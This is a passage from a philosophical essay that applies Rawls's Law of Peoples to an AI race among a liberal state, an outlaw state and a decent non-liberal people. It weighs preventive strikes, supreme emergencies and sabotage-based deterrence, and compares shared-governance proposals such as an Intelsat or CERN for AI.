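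So racing is not always self-defeating. If L knew that O would race whatever L did, racing might be the better of two bad choices, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum concede. But they doubt that any rival is certain to race, and point out that L can influence what O does. L should therefore make a serious offer of mutual restraint before claiming that it has no choice. Such an offer would not have to rely on O's goodwill, since Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* that self-interest could lead countries to agree to a moratorium on superintelligence.

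### Is Kazanistan's exposure a side effect?

L can say that its target is O and that it never meant to gain power over Kazanistan. The Catholic doctrine of double effect, which Rawls compared with his own view of war (pp. 104–105), makes a similar distinction. It forbids attacks on civilians but tolerates civilian deaths that are an unintended and indirect result of a legitimate attack on a military target.

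The comparison partly supports L's case. L does not need Kazanistan to be weak in order to stop O, so it is not using Kazanistan's weakness as a means. But if the exposure is unintended, L should be glad to reduce it when it can do so without helping O. Suppose L could give Kazanistan secure networks, or a vote on how the coalition uses its most powerful systems. If L refuses because it likes having the advantage, Kazanistan's exposure is no longer an unintended side effect.

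Kazanistan also remains exposed for as long as L keeps its superiority. L can reconsider keeping it every year, whereas a bomb that misses its target does its harm at once and the pilot cannot take it back. If O collapses and L keeps its superiority, L can no longer blame Kazanistan's exposure on O.

L might add that Kazanistan is better off at L's mercy than at O's. That is surely true, but L must also consider a future in which neither country dominates Kazanistan. Katzke and Futerman describe a state that thinks only of its own survival. It decides to build superintelligence because it sees a 10 percent risk of losing control if it builds and a 20 percent chance that its rival will build if it does not, and it considers those two outcomes equally bad.

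Kazanistan would calculate differently if L were that state and O were its rival. If L builds, Kazanistan faces a 10 percent chance of disaster and a 90 percent chance of living at L's mercy. If L holds back, Kazanistan faces a 20 percent chance of disaster and an 80 percent chance of staying independent. Suppose disaster counts as 100 units of harm and living at L's mercy is a fifth as bad. The expected harm to Kazanistan is then 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 20 = 28 if L builds and 20 if L holds back, so Kazanistan wants L to hold back. If living at L's mercy is only a tenth as bad as disaster, the expected harm from building falls to 19, and Kazanistan narrowly prefers that L build.

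The self-defense argument can justify exposing Kazanistan to L's power when the danger from O is great enough. If O had a 60 percent chance of building superintelligence first, Kazanistan might want L to win even if it thought living under L's power was half as bad as disaster, since the expected harm would be 55 if L built superintelligence and 60 if L held back. But L cannot settle the question with its own figures, because L has no reason to mind its own power. It should show Kazanistan the evidence and ask whether it agrees to L building superintelligence. If Kazanistan agrees only because L might punish it for refusing, its agreement does not meet the criterion of reciprocity.

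### Can anyone afford restraint?

Political realists would find much of this naive. They hold that no government can be sure what another will do, so a state that limits its own power risks its survival. They would conclude that L should take the lead if it can, and that Kazanistan would do the same in L's place.

Förster reads *The Law of Peoples* as a theory of peace and stability first and of justice second, and as a rejection of realism. Rawls replies to realists that liberal peoples have nothing to fight about and that trade gives them what they lack (pp. 46–47). This does not answer a realist who worries about O. Rawls concedes that one strong state bent on expansion and glory is enough to keep the cycle of war and preparation for war going (p. 48). He concludes that well-ordered peoples need new institutions to constrain outlaw states, and he does not expect those peoples to disarm.

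Rawls also made cooperation conditional. A people honors fair terms "when assured that other peoples will do so as well" (p. 25). L can fairly say that O has given no such assurance. If L and O had agreed to limit their AI and O was secretly breaking that agreement, L would not have to keep to the limits alone.

But O's conduct does not release L from its duties to Kazanistan. If one customer cheats a shopkeeper, she may stop giving him credit, but she may not cheat her other customers. Kazanistan has kept its agreements. It also has no advanced AI, so it could not break an agreement to limit AI even if it wanted to. So L has no assurance problem with Kazanistan, and the realist argument gives L no reason to treat it as a rival.

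A realist could object that Kazanistan, though decent now, could become an outlaw state if its government changes. It could, but so could every other country, including L. If the possibility of future betrayal released a people from its duties, no people would have any. The assurance Rawls had in mind comes from a people's record of keeping the rules (p. 44), so it falls short of certainty.

Kazanistan needs assurance too, since it would have to trust every future government of a victorious L. L rightly refuses to trust O in that way, because O has attacked its neighbors. L has a much better record, so Kazanistan has less to fear from L than L has from O. But L can hardly ask Kazanistan to rely on its goodwill while insisting that its own safety must not depend on another government's. L therefore owes Kazanistan some protection against whatever extra power it needs to counter O.

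L also still has duties toward O. In war, Rawls wrote, well-ordered peoples must respect the human rights of enemy soldiers and civilians as far as possible, and should show by their words and actions what kind of peace they want (p. 96). They must also see the present enemy as a future partner in a just peace (p. 101). These duties apply at least as much in a race that has not become a war. Fulfilling them also makes L safer, because O's rulers have more reason to stop racing if they believe their country would stay independent afterward. Katzke and Futerman note that Amodei's talk of military superiority and an "eternal 1991" gives China and Russia the opposite impression. L could publicly tell O which AI programs it considers a threat, which limits it would accept on its own, and what it would give up if O accepted the same limits.

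## Could anyone strike first, or suspend the rules in an emergency?

Suppose O, the outlaw state, rejects every offer of mutual limits and keeps building. L, the liberal people, could argue that it may attack O's data centers before O's AI is ready, or that the danger is too great for the ordinary moral rules to apply. If either argument works for L, other countries might use it against L, because an overwhelming lead in AI by L can frighten them too.

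### Pre-emption and prevention

Pre-emptive force is used against an attack that is about to begin, while preventive force is used against a threat that may grow later. If O is fueling missiles aimed at L's cities, L pre-empts the attack by destroying the missiles on the ground. If O is training an AI system that might let it defeat L three years from now, an attack on the data center is preventive.

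Levy's *Preventive War* defines preventive war as the use of military force to forestall an unfavorable shift in power between two states. An attack on a rival's AI program would fit this definition well. A country is most tempted to launch such a war when it expects to fall behind. Dale Copeland argues that Japan attacked the United States in 1941 because its leaders expected economic and military decline, partly from trade restrictions that would cut Japan off from resources it badly needed. O may therefore have more reason than L to strike first, since O is behind and L's export controls deny it chips.

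Rawls had no separate doctrine of preventive force. He allowed well-ordered peoples to fight when an outlaw state's expansionist policies seriously endanger them, and policies can be dangerous long before any troops move. But he wrote that the outlaw state's aims must "bring about the war" (p. 94), which suggests that the outlaw state has to make war unavoidable.

Rawls added in a footnote that he was following the political theorist Michael Walzer and did not think he differed from him significantly (p. 95). The footnote belongs to a passage about who is to blame for a war, so it does not prove that Rawls accepted Walzer's view of first strikes. Roberts, in *War and Peace in The Law of Peoples*, argues that Rawls's account of force is closer to Kant's hope for a peaceful federation of states than to Walzer's theory. On that reading, Rawls would hardly be more willing to allow first strikes,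 so Walzer's test is a reasonable guide to the most he would have permitted.

### Walzer's test for a first strike

Walzer, in *Just and Unjust Wars*, rejects purely preventive attacks but does not make a state wait until an attack is imminent. It may strike first if it faces a "sufficient threat", which has three parts:

- The adversary clearly intends to do harm.
- It is preparing actively enough to make that intention dangerous.
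- Waiting, or doing anything other than fighting, would greatly increase the risk.

Walzer's example of a legitimate first strike is the Six-Day War. In May 1967 Egypt massed troops in the Sinai, expelled the United Nations force there and closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli shipping. President Nasser announced that if war came, Egypt's goal would be to destroy Israel. Israel attacked on June 5. Walzer thinks Egypt probably did not intend to start the war. But it could keep its regular army on the border indefinitely, while Israel depended on reservists who could not stay in uniform for long, so Israel would have been open to attack at any time.

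A war fought only to preserve the balance of power fails this test. European rulers used to argue for fighting a rising neighbor early, while they could still win with tolerable losses. At the start of the eighteenth century, Britain and its allies went to war to keep the French king's family from dominating Europe through the Spanish throne. The Swiss jurist Emer de Vattel based his theory of justified prevention on this case but admitted that the allies had turned out to be too suspicious. Walzer objects that soldiers in such a war kill people who may have been doing nothing threatening, because of a danger that may never arrive.

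Walzer also denies that ordinary military preparations in an arms race count as a threat, unless they violate a limit the rivals have agreed on, formally or tacitly. L therefore may not attack O's AI program just because it is large or might end L's lead. O's past attacks on its neighbors are not enough to justify an attack either, because Walzer requires current and particular signs of danger.

Such signs are harder to interpret in AI development than in troop movements. An army massed at a border has few peaceful uses, but a data center can be used to design drones one month and medicines the next. L might find it easier to show that waiting was dangerous, if it had good evidence that O's AI would soon be improving too fast for anyone to resist. L would then be in something like Israel's position, since delay would favor O. But governments in arms races often believe that delay will hurt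 them, and L would still have to show that O intended to attack.

An agreement to limit AI would make O's intentions easier to judge. If O had promised not to build systems above a certain level and L caught it building one in secret, L would have evidence of bad faith as well as of growing power. The breach alone would not justify war, since O might have cheated out of fear. But L would have a much better case for striking first than it would without an agreement.

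### Should there be an exception for rogue states?

Walzer's test may permit force too late against a ruler like Hitler. In *The Preventive Use of Force* (2004), Allen Buchanan and Robert Keohane point out that Britain and France had better reason to regard Germany as a threat in 1939 than in 1936, but by then the threat was harder to avert.

David Luban (2004), in an article also called *Preventive War*, looks for an exception that would cover such cases without permitting too many wars. He rejects a general right to preventive war because it would allow almost any pair of hostile states to attack each other, such as India and Pakistan, or the United States and the Soviet Union during the Cold War. Leaders would also have to rely on forecasts that reasonable people dispute, and once the war began, nobody would learn whether the forecast had been right.

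The problem is serious even if the forecasters are good. Suppose L's intelligence agencies assess 200 foreign AI programs over the years, and 10 are real bids for domination. The agencies correctly identify 9 of these but also raise false alarms about 19 of the 190 harmless programs. They have judged nine programs in ten correctly, but if L attacks all 28 that they flagged, about two-thirds of its attacks hit harmless programs.

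Luban would allow preventive war only against rogue states that pose serious threats. He thinks the comparison with the 1930s makes sense only because of what Hitler's regime was like. Hitler had advocated aggression and glorified violence from the start of his career, so other governments did not have to guess his intentions from his weapons. If strong states instead attacked any rival that tried to build up its power, they would be violently suppressing weaker countries forever.

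Only the threatened country may use the exception, not a third party, so Luban doubts that it covered the American invasion of Iraq in 2003. The threat must physically endanger the country's people and homeland, so L could not bomb O's data centers to protect its companies' profits. Luban also excludes dangers that the other state does not create deliberately. Oddly, this means L could not use the exception if O's scientists were about to lose control of an AI system by accident, even if the accident might kill as many people as a war.

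Luban and Walzer differ mainly about a rival that clearly means to attack but is not yet able to:

| O's situation | Walzer's test | Luban's exception |
| --- | --- | --- |
| It builds larger AI systems, as L does | L may not strike | L may not strike |
| It plans to conquer L but is years from being able to | L may not strike yet | L may strike if the threat is serious enough |
| It plans to conquer L and is weeks from being able to | L may strike if nothing else would work | L may strike if nothing else would work |
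| It may lose control of its AI by accident | L may not strike | L may not strike |

The philosopher Henry Shue worries more about how rivals would respond to such a policy. In *Preemption, Prevention and Predation* (2005), he develops an argument by the strategist Thomas Schelling. As long as states expect one another not to strike first, each can safely wait, and its waiting makes it safe for the others to wait. If L announces that it will attack dangerous AI programs, O has a reason to attack L first. L then has a new reason to attack O, and both can claim self-defense.

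Shue grants that this argument fails against an enemy who will attack no matter what others do. He was writing about terrorists, but a government determined to conquer regardless of the consequences would be similar. Even then, L would have to identify its target correctly and attack nobody else. If L mistakenly bombed a peaceful country's laboratory, Kazanistan would have to wonder whether L would attack it next.

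### Putting the decision under outside control

Buchanan and Keohane define preventive force as military action in anticipation of harm that is neither occurring nor imminent. They argue that it can be justified only within institutions that hold governments accountable. Luban would leave the decision to use it to the country that feels threatened.

Under their proposal, L would enter a contract with a diverse group of states and present its evidence to the UN Security Council. It would also agree in advance that an impartial body could investigate after the attack. If the investigators found that L's claims were false or its attack disproportionate, L would face sanctions. Countries that had opposed a justified attack could also face sanctions. If the Council blocked the attack, L could take its case to a coalition of democratic states with similar rules.

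The plan would discourage governments from exaggerating, because they would later have to answer for what they said. Buchanan and Keohane note that nine months after invading Iraq, the United States had still not shown that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, or that there had been good reason to think so.

The plan has several problems when applied to AI. L might have to reveal how it spies on O, and O would have time to move its best systems. If AI advanced within weeks, O might finish while the Council was still debating. A coalition of democracies would also leave out Kazanistan, which has as much at stake as any democracy and would be included in the common forum Rawls wanted for well-ordered peoples.

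A more serious problem is that L might become too strong to punish. Buchanan and Keohane consider a powerful state that promises compensation and then refuses to pay. They suggest that such a state hand over assets in advance for others to hold. That could work as long as the others can keep the assets from L. Once L has decisive superiority, it could take them back, so the institutions would have to be in place before the race is over.

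### The supreme emergency exemption

Rawls allowed one exception to the rules of war. In a "supreme emergency", a term he took from Walzer, a well-ordered people may attack enemy civilians directly (pp. 98–99). Other prohibitions remain in force, including the one against torturing prisoners.

His example was Britain in the Second World War. He thought that bombing German cities was arguably justifiable while Britain stood alone and had no other means to break Germany's superior power. This period began when France fell in June 1940 and lasted at least until the Soviet Union had beaten off the first German assault in 1941. He thought it arguably extended to the end of the Battle of Stalingrad in February 1943, but that the bombing of Dresden two years later was clearly too late. For the bombing to be justified, Britain also had to be sure that it would do substantial good.

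Rawls gave two reasons why Germany could not be allowed to win. Nazism threatened incalculable moral and political evil for civilized life everywhere, and the future of constitutional democracy in Europe was at stake. He stressed that Hitler saw no possibility of a political relationship with his enemies and meant to rule them by terror.

The United States was never in such an emergency in its war with Japan. American leaders argued that the atomic bombs would end the war sooner and save American soldiers' lives, but Rawls did not accept this as a reason to attack civilians. He thought the United States owed the Japanese people an offer of negotiations first (pp. 99–101). He also mentioned that some scholars think American leaders wanted to impress the Soviet Union with their power, and called this reason particularly damning if true. A state seeking AI superiority could be tempted to use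 its new weapons for the same purpose.

The exemption changes how a people may fight a war it already has the right to fight, so it does not permit a peacetime race. L is not at war, and it does not have to attack civilians to build AI. Kazanistan is not L's enemy, so even a real emergency in a war with O would not suspend L's duties to Kazanistan.

### Would a permanent tyranny be different?

L could still argue that if Britain was allowed to kill German civilians to stop Hitler, L should be allowed the lesser wrong of putting Kazanistan at its mercy, without killing anyone, to stop a tyranny just as bad. An AI tyranny might also last much longer than Hitler's, because its rulers would not depend on people who could turn against them. And since Rawls thought that Britain could invoke the exemption on behalf of all well-ordered societies, L could say that it was acting for Kazanistan too.

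The argument has force if O is about to win and would rule as Hitler did. But in June 1940 nobody had to predict German aggression, because Germany had already conquered much of Europe. L would be relying on a forecast about a technology that might not work as expected. L also could not be sure that racing would help, because the race might provoke a war or produce AI that nobody can control.

An emergency also has to end. Rawls could say roughly when Britain's emergency was over, and British pilots could then stop bombing cities. If L invoked the exemption, it would have to say in advance what would end the emergency and how it would then give up its extra power.

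O might also claim an emergency. Jeremy Waldron, in *Reflections on "Supreme Emergency"*, asks whether the idea applies neutrally, so that a country's enemies could use it too. If fear of permanent foreign rule is enough to justify the exemption, O can invoke it against L. Rawls's version avoids this because it protects only well-ordered societies, but O's rulers will not accept that they are excluded. Kazanistan is well-ordered, so it could invoke the exemption against L if L became a tyranny.

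Philosophers disagree about whether even the original exemption is defensible. Rawls's idea of a supreme emergency justifies acts by their results, and Medina (2024) examines how this relates to his largely Kantian theory of justice. Critics accuse Walzer of a similar inconsistency because he rejects utilitarian arguments elsewhere. *Reconsidering "Supreme Emergencies"* (Lund 2011) defends Walzer, partly because he limits the exemption to cases of imminent and morally disastrous defeat. This defense would no longer apply if L extended the exemption to a peacetime race that might last for years.

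At most, then, L could extend the exemption to the last weeks before a tyrant's almost certain victory, after everything else had failed. It could not justify years of building up to decisive superiority as a precaution.

### Could Kazanistan resist L?

Rawls gave decent peoples the same right of self-defense as liberal ones (p. 92), so if L attacked Kazanistan to gain power, Kazanistan could fight back.

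Kazanistan may not attack L merely because L is close to decisive superiority. L has not shown that it intends any harm, and the rule that protects O's AI program from L also protects L's program from everyone else.

That changes if L starts making demands. Rawls's footnote about oppressive terms (p. 48) mentions only liberal peoples, but it should also cover decent peoples, since they have institutions worth defending and an equal claim to respect. Suppose L demands the right to read all of Kazanistan's government communications and approve its ministers, and threatens to attack if Kazanistan refuses. No self-respecting people could accept this, and Kazanistan would have a right to fight.

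Early in the race, Kazanistan and its friends might together be strong enough to stop L, but L has done nothing to justify an attack. Once L makes its demands, they have the right to fight but would probably lose. This is a serious problem for Walzer's test, which assumes that a country can still defend itself when a threat becomes clear. Kazanistan could appeal to his general rule that a state may respond to threats of war with force if failing to do so would seriously risk its independence. But L has not threatened war, and if growing power alone counted as a threat, L could attack O for the same reason.

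So Kazanistan has to act early by means short of war. It can refuse to host L's data centers or sell L scarce minerals, ally with other weak countries, and publicly ask L for safeguards. Vattel thought if an ambitious state refused such safeguards, others could go to war. Walzer disagrees, but L's refusal would still help other countries judge its intentions.

Kazanistan might even cooperate with O. In the Second World War, Britain fought alongside Stalin's Soviet Union because neither could safely let Germany win. Kazanistan could share warnings with O about L's AI, provided it did not help O attack anyone. This would be risky because O might want decisive superiority for itself.

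### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed another way to stop a bid for dominance. Major powers would deter one another by threatening to disable any AI project that came close to giving its owner control over the rest. The paper calls this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If it worked, no government would expect to win the race, so none would have much reason to try.

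The proposal has some appeal for a follower of Rawls because it aims to prevent anyone from gaining decisive superiority, and it could protect Kazanistan, which has no means of making such a threat itself. Rawls accepted nuclear deterrence against outlaw states, but he would have regarded the result as a temporary balance of forces (p. 45), not as stability for the right reasons.

Carrying out the sabotage threat would be a preventive use of force, because it would come before any attack, whereas nuclear retaliation comes after one. Sabotage that damaged only computers would be easier to justify than an invasion. Walzer warns against treating every hostile act short of war as a sign that war is coming, since a state may use limited violence to keep a quarrel small. But O's government might still take the sabotage as a sign of war, especially if it could not tell whether L was about to attack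 its nuclear forces as well.

Critics also doubt that states could tell when a rival had come too close to dominance, since AI has no obvious equivalent of a nuclear test. A successful attack might gain the attacker only a few months before the rival rebuilt somewhere safer. Shue's vicious circle applies too, because a country that expects sabotage has a reason to disable its rival's means of carrying it out.

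The scheme would be safer and easier to defend if the rivals openly agreed where the line was. O would then know which projects were safe, something it could not tell from a vague warning that L will stop anything dangerous. Crossing the line would also violate an agreed limit, so Walzer can count it as a threat.

Kazanistan would still depend on the rivalry between L and O. If they agreed to dominate separate parts of the world, neither would have a reason to sabotage the other's AI, and Kazanistan could not stop either of them.

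## On what terms could decent peoples accept a large lead?

Kazanistan's best chance is to agree on terms with L early, while L still needs other countries' chips, minerals or support against O. L has a reason to agree too, since a people that only wants protection from O gives up little by promising not to dominate anyone else.

Rawls set no terms for a country with a large technological lead, but his standard for what can be asked of other societies can be used to test them. The Law of Peoples asks other societies only for what they can reasonably grant "without submitting to a position of inferiority or domination" (p. 121). Applied to L, his provisions for diplomacy, trade and aid suggest five conditions: a declared and limited purpose, outside verification, a voice for decent peoples, access to benefits without political strings, and an end to exclusive control.

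### Promises that others can check

Rawls wanted citizens as well as officials to take part in explaining foreign policy to other peoples. Citizens should ask what policy they would defend if they were in office, and reject candidates who ignore the reasons that peoples owe one another (pp. 56–57). L's government could help them by publishing what its lead is for and how large it needs to be. A pledge to stay strong enough to defeat an attack by O, unlike a pledge to stay dominant, states a purpose that Kazanistan can share and that L's voters can use to judge their government.

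L can answer the charge that it wants relative strength for its own sake by seeking a lead only for a limited purpose. If L commits to that limit in a treaty, the second of the eight principles obliges it to comply (p. 37). But L would be just as powerful as before, and a later government could break the treaty.

Kazanistan therefore needs a way to check. Much of what matters in AI happens inside data centers, out of outsiders' sight, but inspectors could examine how L uses the largest ones and whether the AI it sells abroad contains a hidden off switch. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, want the United States to speed up work on verification technology so that parties who distrust each other can still make agreements. They also want it to extend its lead over China, partly to gain leverage in negotiations. Kazanistan would welcome the verification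 technology but has reason to worry about the leverage that a similar lead would give L.

Verification assures Kazanistan about what L is doing now, but it can't protect Kazanistan from what L might do later. An honest inspector might report that L is keeping every promise and could still conquer Kazanistan within hours.

### A voice for decent peoples

Rawls imagined three organizations that peoples would set up together (pp. 42–43). One would keep trade fair, another would lend money, and the third would be the Confederation of Peoples.

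AI has no such organization. Tallberg, Erman and colleagues (2023) report in *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that international organizations launched 166 AI governance initiatives from 2015 to 2021, but none of these organizations had become the central regulator. They also argue that global rules should have fair procedures as well as good results. By that standard, L could wrong Kazanistan by leaving it out of decisions made on its behalf, even if those decisions were excellent.

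A binding vote would make Kazanistan much less dependent on L's goodwill, at least on the decisions that matter most, while a right to be heard would not. But if every people could veto everything, one frightened or bribed government could block the defense against O. A reasonable compromise would let L use its AI to repel an attack without other peoples' consent, but require their consent before L used its most powerful systems abroad for anything else.

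This would answer the complaint that liberal peoples write the rules and decent peoples can only accept or reject them. It would not satisfy cosmopolitans, because Kazanistan's rulers would cast its vote, and the religious minorities they exclude from high office might disagree with them.

### What L owes in benefits

Rawls limited the duty of assistance to burdened societies, so it does not require L to share its AI with everyone. The duty ends once a society can run liberal or decent institutions of its own, even if it is still relatively poor (p. 111).

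Rawls defended this limit with an example (p. 117). Two countries start out equally rich. One industrializes and saves more, while the other prefers a more leisurely, pastoral life. Some decades later the first is twice as rich as the second. He thought it would be wrong to tax the first country to benefit the second, because both had made their own decisions.

L could argue that it chose to invest in AI and Kazanistan did not. That is a good argument for keeping most of the money, provided that Kazanistan could also have invested and L's export controls did not prevent it. But Rawls also worried that inequality can make political processes unfair (pp. 114–115), which applies even if nobody in Kazanistan is poor. For example, a government that cannot run its hospitals without L's AI is in a weak position to argue with L about the rules of trade.

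L owes Kazanistan fair access to AI, including the freedom to buy from others, because Rawls's rules for trade assume that large economies will not monopolize the market (p. 43). L does not owe it equal wealth. L should also not make access conditional on liberal reform, since such conditions can become a form of pressure.

L owes burdened societies more, though AI alone may not help them much. Rawls cited the economist Amartya Sen, who studied four famines and found that the main problem was that governments failed to distribute the food they had (p. 109). AI that improved harvests would not have solved that problem. L would do better to train local staff and hand over systems they can run themselves, because assistance is meant to make a society independent. L may still insist on human rights. Rawls allowed donors to ask for protection of women's basic rights, for example, and did not think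 this improperly undermined a society's religion or culture (pp. 110–111).

Access on these terms would deal with much of the objection about economic dependence. It would do nothing about L's military power.

### When exclusive control should end

Rawls called the duty of assistance a "principle of transition", with a target and a cutoff point (pp. 118–119). He did not apply this idea to military power, but it fits L's exclusive control of the most powerful AI, because only the danger from O could justify that control.

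L might promise to give up exclusive control once O is no longer a threat. But if L decides when that has happened, it can always find another reason to worry. A fixed date avoids this problem but might fall in the middle of a crisis. A better rule would end L's control after five years unless most well-ordered peoples voted to extend it, so L would have to persuade the others to let it continue. Once L's control ended, a joint body could run the most powerful systems, or L could let peaceful countries build their own.

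An end date answers the objection that L's supremacy would become a permanent empire. Kazanistan would still be exposed for the first five years and would have to hope that L would give up its supremacy.

### An Intelsat for AI

The most detailed proposal for sharing control is modeled on Intelsat, the international organization that built the first global system of communications satellites. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes how the United States, which could have built the system alone, chose to share it to win support during the Cold War. In 1964 it signed interim agreements with European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia. The agreements gave the United States 60.1 percent of the votes, but important decisions needed another 12.5 percent, so at least some Europeans had to agree. The members also promised to negotiate permanent terms,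 which took effect in 1973 and capped the American share at 40 percent.

Intelsat shows that a leading country can agree to give other countries a voice and to set a date for renegotiating its own control. But the United States kept developing countries out of the first negotiations, partly because it expected them to want one vote per country. It also expected its technological lead to shrink, so it was promising to give up influence it would probably have lost anyway. A country leading in AI may expect its lead to grow, which would give it less reason to make a similar promise.

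Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) contains a draft treaty for an "Intelsat for AGI". Its nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The United States would hold 52 percent of the equity and the other founders 15 percent between them. Votes would be proportional to equity, so the United States could make ordinary decisions alone. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. Together the founders would have 67 percent of the votes, just enough to pass major decisions without other members' support.

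Kazanistan could pay to join as an ordinary member. If it stayed outside but agreed not to train frontier models, it would count as a country "in good standing" and share in 10 percent of the equity. The treaty would divide half of this equally among countries and half by population. Suppose 200 countries with a total of 8 billion people qualify, and Kazanistan has 40 million people. It would get 0.025 percent of the equity from each half (5 ÷ 200 from the first and 5 × 40 ÷ 8,000 from the second). If the project made a profit of $1 trillion a year, Kazanistan's 0.05 percent would be worth $500 million a year, or $12.50 per person.

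The money would be useful, but under the draft, influence over decisions is a benefit of membership, so Kazanistan would apparently get the money without a vote. A seat on the board requires more than 1 percent of the investment, which is 20 times Kazanistan's free share. Forethought admits that the group of founders is unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population, but defends it as perhaps the only feasible way to put any international check on the United States.

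A worse problem from a Rawlsian point of view is that the treaty lists a promise not to violate countries' sovereignty among the rewards for good standing. As a decent people, Kazanistan is already entitled to have its sovereignty respected. The founders may reasonably withhold profits from a country that refuses to stop training frontier models, but they may not treat its independence as something it has to earn.

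### A laboratory like CERN

CERN, the European laboratory for particle physics, is a more equal model. Its member states pay according to their national income but have one vote each, which is close to Rawls's idea that larger peoples can contribute more without gaining a higher standing. CERN's convention rules out military work and requires it to make its results generally available.

Kazanistan would much prefer this arrangement to an Intelsat for AI, if it could become a full member. Associate members of CERN, such as Pakistan, have no vote. L would like it less, because O could read everything the laboratory published. Forethought doubts that a scientific laboratory is the closest precedent, since people will probably use AGI mainly for commercial purposes. A joint laboratory would make more sense for research that protects everyone, such as ways of controlling AI or detecting new diseases.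 L could still keep its weapons research elsewhere, so the laboratory would reduce L's lead only in the fields it covered.

### Pacing the frontier

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) proposed slowing AI development so that safety work could keep up. First, companies would give independent evaluators the kind of access employees have. Companies in democracies would then coordinate on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from their governments. Finally, democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, which he thinks would be considerably harder, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

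The plan could help Kazanistan even though it is meant to preserve the American lead. Suppose L is a year ahead of everyone else and AI capability doubles every six months. L's AI is then four times as capable as anyone else's. If everyone slows to one doubling a year, the same one-year lead makes L's AI only twice as capable. Other countries would also have more time to prepare.

The evaluators come closest to meeting the condition of outside verification. Amodei (2026) reports in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that they had begun work at Anthropic by November, and proposes including them in a law that would also limit how far AI may improve itself. But they check whether a company develops AI safely, and Kazanistan also needs to know whether L's government plans to use that AI against it. Kazanistan would also want some evaluators to come from other countries than L.

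Governments should also watch agreements between companies, because Rawls assumed that large economies would not form cartels (p. 43). Companies that agree on when to release new models could also keep prices high. Governments should therefore allow companies to agree on safety but still forbid them to agree on prices.

The plan has no clear place for a decent people without advanced AI. Kazanistan is not a democracy, so it has no part in the second step. It also has no frontier AI to slow down, so the third step does not require its agreement. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* found a similar pattern in Amodei's June essay, which treated cooperation mainly as an alliance of like-minded democracies.

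China had different objections to the plan. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, as saying that it protects American hegemony and excludes China from AI governance. Amodei wants to include China, but on terms that preserve the American lead. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he supports continued chip restrictions and that he says a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies.

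### The dialogue between the United States and China

The two governments began their own talks in the same month. *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (China Daily, 2026) described exchanges about AI between their economic and trade teams. Days later, the governments agreed to what the White House called a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reported that it would cover both risks and benefits.

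In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the US and China were setting up a direct channel to warn each other of serious AI incidents. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) also reports that he expects them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Neither measure limits how powerful either country may become.

Kazanistan benefits if the channel prevents an accidental war. But an AI system that escapes its developer's control could reach Kazanistan's networks as easily as China's, and only the two powers would get the warning. They could fix this with little effort by passing warnings on to every country at risk.

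A voice in the talks would be harder to get. UA.News' *Treasury Secretary Bessent announces US-China dialogue on AI* reports that the presidents planned to advance the dialogue in Shenzhen, on the sidelines of a November summit of Asia-Pacific economies. Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Vietnam belong to that group, so their governments would be at the summit but not in the dialogue. They might do better if they asked for a seat together. In the Intelsat negotiations, European countries bargained as a bloc and gained influence that none would have had alone.

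| Condition | Intelsat for AGI | CERN for AI | Pacing plan | US–China dialogue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Limited purpose | Broad: safe and beneficial AGI | Peaceful research | Time for safety work, while keeping the US lead | Avoiding accidents and misunderstandings |
| Outside verification | Among the founders | Through published results | Evaluators inside companies | None announced |
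| Voice for decent peoples | Only for those that invest | One vote each, for full members | None | None |
| Access to benefits | A small share of profits and paid access | Published results | Not covered | Not covered |
| End of exclusive control | New terms within five years of AGI, and by 2045 | No exclusive control of results | None | None |

### Can shared control work?

Critics of shared control can say that it is too slow. The Intelsat agreements took two years to negotiate even though the United States was in a hurry, and AI could change completely in that time. But the members of a joint project could let L respond to attacks at once and require a vote only for steps that increase L's power over others. Delaying a dangerous new system by a month for a vote may be worthwhile, unless O uses the month to catch up.

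Sharing control may also make the technology easier for outlaw states to steal. A reader commenting on *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* thought it would be hard, if not impossible, to stop the technology from spreading, and that this alone might make such a project undesirable. Suppose any founder that holds a copy of a model has a 2 percent chance per year of losing it to spies. If nine founders hold copies instead of one, and the thefts are independent, the yearly risk that at least one copy leaks rises from 2 percent to 1 − 0.98⁹, or about 17 percent.

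Forethought suggests encrypting the model and giving each founder only a part, so that six of the nine would have to cooperate to unlock it. Spies would have to steal six parts, or steal the model while it was running. Kazanistan would not need a part, since it can vote on how L uses a system without having a copy. But it would need trustworthy information about the system to cast an informed vote.

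The most serious objection is that no agreement can bind a country that has decisive superiority. Forethought asks whether anyone could enforce a member's commitments in that case, and leaves the question open. To address this, the later draft treaty would place half of the project's computing power outside the United States and give the leaders of every founding country access to switches that could shut the data centers down. The founders would also try to build AI that is not loyal to any one country or person.

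These measures would make a takeover harder, but L could still seize the data centers on its own territory and remove the switches. It might also retrain the AI to obey it before anyone noticed. The measures are most likely to work if L accepts them while it still depends on others. The United States relies on Dutch machines and Taiwanese factories for its best chips, so those suppliers could make their cooperation conditional on safeguards for everyone. Kazanistan has much less to bargain with and would need the suppliers' help.
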